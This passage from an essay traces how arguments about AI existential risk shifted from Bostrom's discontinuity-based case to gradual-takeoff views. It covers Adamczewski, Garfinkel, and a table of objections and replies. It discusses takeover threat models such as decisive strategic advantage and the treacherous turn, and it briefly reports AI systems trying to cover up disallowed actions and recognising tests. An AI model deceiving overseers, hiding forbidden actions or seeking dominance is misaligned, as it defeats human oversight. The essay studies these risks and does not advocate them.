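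These are changes of emphasis, because someone can believe both that careless developers would probably cause a catastrophe and that never building AGI would be a great loss. They seem quite different from the explicit concessions Yudkowsky made to Hanson in 2013 and after AlphaGo lost a game in 2016.

### Adamczewski on what depends on a sudden jump

Two people who took the risk seriously re-examined the argument to see which parts still held. One of them, Tom Adamczewski, wrote *A shift in arguments for AI risk* at Bostrom's institute in February 2019. He published it that May, "despite significant flaws", because he was starting a new job and had no time to revise it.

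He thought Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe was likely depended on a discontinuity. By his account, three parts of the argument need one:

- **Decisive strategic advantage:** One AI can take over only if it is far stronger than every other AI.
- **No trial and error:** If AI improves gradually, people can make their mistakes on weaker systems and learn from them.
- **The treacherous turn:** If AI improves gradually, some systems will probably try to deceive people before they are good enough at it to succeed.

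Adamczewski then looked at what people were arguing instead. Christiano and Grace no longer assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but still thought the danger came from AI with the wrong goals. Rohin Shah pointed out in a summary of the essay that their argument depends on the gap between AIs and people, while a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the best AI and the next best. Others no longer assumed that AI would have the wrong goals either, and worried that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode human values.

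Adamczewski found that these newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's. He also thought the dangers unrelated to an AI's goals were rarely large enough to count as existential. He asked people in the field to say which argument motivated them, partly because the answer affects what research they should do.

One commenter thought this history was oversimplified. Early writers had also worried about whether an AI would keep its values while it rewrote itself, a concern unrelated to sudden growth. And the supposedly newer worry about arms races assumes that the racers expect a sudden gain for whoever gets there first.

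### Garfinkel on the classic arguments

Ben Garfinkel worked at the same institute, and Adamczewski credited him with many of the ideas in the essay. The two critiques are therefore not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, spoke to a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. He said that the published case for an AI catastrophe by accident consisted mostly of Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, and that most of it predated the rise of deep learning. He doubted three parts of the usual story:

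- One system suddenly becomes far more capable than all others.
- Its makers build a capable machine first and give it a goal afterwards. In machine learning, he said, developers usually start with a goal or some form of feedback, and the system becomes capable while learning from it.
- Human preferences are too subtle for a machine to learn. Machines had already learned to recognize faces and fly helicopters, which nobody can specify precisely either.

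He still favoured more work on AI safety and governance because he thought fewer than a hundred people in the world were doing it with the very long term in mind.

*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, July 2020) is a long interview with Garfinkel, who then answered readers' questions about it in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. There he said he did not think the orthogonality thesis or instrumental convergence was false, but he objected that many writers had treated them as nearly enough to establish a high risk. The premise he thought might be false was that growth would be sudden, extreme and confined to one place. He put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at 0.1 to 1 percent, which he considered low for his field but high enough to justify a lot of work.

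Garfinkel thought two unlikely things had to happen for people to wipe themselves out by accident. Training methods that seemed promising would have to produce murderous systems, and the problem would have to go unnoticed until such a system existed. If each has a 10 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 1 percent, the top of his range. But a system that turns out murderous despite a promising method probably has faults that are hard to detect. If nobody notices the problem in half of those cases, the chance of both is 5 percent.

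He expected people to see failed or harmless acts of deception first if progress was gradual. He was right, since Anthropic's Lindsey has described AI systems trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. But Shah had explained in his comments on Adamczewski's essay that early warnings might not be enough, because the fault may be hard to fix and people may keep using a system that is "aligned enough" to be useful.

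Garfinkel's point about goals has held up less well. One reader objected in 2020 that GPT-3 looked like a system that became capable first and would get its goals later. Companies now train models on vast amounts of text before shaping their conduct. Garfinkel was still right that nobody types a goal into a finished machine, because developers shape that conduct with examples and feedback.

### Changed minds or new people

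In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel warned of "justification drift". He said that if a community stays equally interested in AI while its reasons keep changing, its members should suspect themselves of motivated reasoning. By 2020, he was fairly sure that over the previous three years the community had, on average, moved away from expecting sudden progress. This bothered him because many of the arguments behind the shift could have been published more than a decade earlier, and some had been.

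In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), Richard Ngo considered several explanations for such shifts. One was that only the emphasis had changed, because readers had misinterpreted the early proponents or the proponents had overemphasized some of their beliefs. He thought the other explanations, if true, would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety, and he doubted that any single explanation accounted for everything.

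A colleague of Garfinkel's replied that most people he knew had not changed their views. He said that younger researchers had joined the field and tended to agree with Christiano, and that staff at leading organizations were already saying in summer 2017 that the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model" had been replaced. Shah's own experience was closer to Garfinkel's.

A field can abandon an argument without anyone conceding that it was wrong. If ten researchers all expect a sudden takeoff and thirty newcomers who expect a gradual one join them, support for a sudden takeoff falls from 100 to 25 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. Outsiders may then never hear that the argument has lost support. Garfinkel thought the classic arguments were more prominent outside the core of the safety community than inside it, and that vocal critics such as Pinker were mostly still responding to them. He wanted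 proponents to admit the arguments' weaknesses publicly. A reader asked whether Bostrom or Yudkowsky had responded to Garfinkel's criticisms, but nobody answered.

### Eight objections and their replies

The table gives the earliest critic among the exchanges of this period, even where somebody else had the idea before.

| Objection | First critic | Response | Where it returned |
|---|---|---|---|
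| One project will not outgrow the world | Hanson, 2008 and 2014 | Conceded in part | Christiano, 2018 |
| Intelligence does not convert easily into power | Davis, 2014 | Conceded in part | Ceglowski's desert island, 2016 |
| Machines have no motives of their own | Searle, 2014 | Answered, in its weaker form | Drexler's services, 2019 |
| A smart machine would not misread its goals | Loosemore, 2014 | Answered | Garfinkel, 2018 |
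| Good behaviour in tests is evidence of safety | Danaher, 2015 | Ignored | Dispute over models that recognize tests, 2026 |
| The argument says too little about institutions | Brundage, 2015 | Conceded in part | Debates over regulation, 2026 |
| Many AI systems would restrain one another | OpenAI's founders, 2015 | Answered | Drexler's competing services, 2019 |
| AI experts are not worried | Naam, 2015 | Answered | Etzioni, 2016 |

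The entry for Hanson combines the records of Yudkowsky, who answered him at length and also moved towards his position, and Bostrom, who went on treating a dominant project as possible without showing that it was likely. Younger writers made the more serious attempt to rescue this part of the argument. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes a jump from growth that is "continuous, but fast", which follows a single accelerating trend. Kokotajlo had already argued that one project could win without a jump.

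On power, Bostrom and Bensinger both conceded in their notes that an AI might need large equipment, but neither revised his claims about speed.

The replies about motive refuted the claim that a dangerous machine would have to be conscious or malicious. They did much less to answer Pinker's stronger suggestion that a machine could be very clever and want nothing beyond its current task. Loosemore got a better answer. His central claim was that intelligence alone would make a machine correct its goal, and Bensinger addressed it directly by distinguishing between knowing what people want and caring about it.

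"Ignored" is the least certain entry. Neither Bostrom nor MIRI seems to have published a reply to Danaher, but they may never have seen his paper, or may have thought the treacherous turn already covered it. The entry on institutions is also debatable, because Bostrom's policy paper addressed only some of Brundage's complaints.

Scott Alexander answered OpenAI's founders mainly by assuming a sudden takeoff, which makes their plan easy to attack. Bostrom's openness paper also considered gradual progress, the case in which the plan is strongest. Garfinkel doubted that takeoff would be sudden, but he agreed with Bostrom that we shouldn't count on several badly misaligned AIs to balance one another out. He compared relying on this to endangered gorillas counting on wars between human communities to protect them.

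Proponents' most useful answer was about expert opinion. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about danger in his survey. Dafoe had already helped Grace run a survey that included the topic.

### Critics who ignored the replies

Yorick Wilks, a veteran AI researcher, reviewed Bostrom's book in 2017 in *Will There Be Superintelligence and Would It Hate Us?* and called superintelligence an "unsubstantiated hypothesis" that belonged more to science fiction than to AI. Wilks (2019) repeated the passage in a May lecture. "Unsubstantiated" is fair for some of Bostrom's steps, such as his assumption that improvement gets easier as an AI gets smarter, but applying it to the whole idea doesn't show which step fails. The question about hatred in Wilks's title was also out of date, since MIRI had explained in 2014 that the danger does not depend on hatred.

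Ceglowski likewise left out most of the published replies to his points. Etzioni responded to Dafoe and Russell, but not to their main objection. Other critics made more effort to engage with opposing views. Lawrence revised his definition of intelligence when readers criticized it, Loosemore wrote a longer version that quoted his opponents, and Hanson spent years asking people to show him where he was wrong.

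*Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* complains that "We have no good critics", meaning people who are both qualified to refute the arguments and seriously invested in doing so. Its examples are Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who thought the arguments too obviously wrong to be worth much more of their time. The complaint is unfair to Hanson and Drexler, but it is right about leading machine-learning researchers. Garfinkel noticed the same lack of critics, and added that people outside AI may keep quiet for fear of sounding ignorant.

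The gap was still open in 2025, when Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues tried to fill it. Their paper, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructs three objections common in the media: that talk of extinction distracts from present problems, that the real danger is human failings rather than AI, and that people will have many chances to intervene before a catastrophe. Geist had already complained about distraction in 2015, Searle had located the danger in the people who program the machines, and Davis had relied on an off switch.
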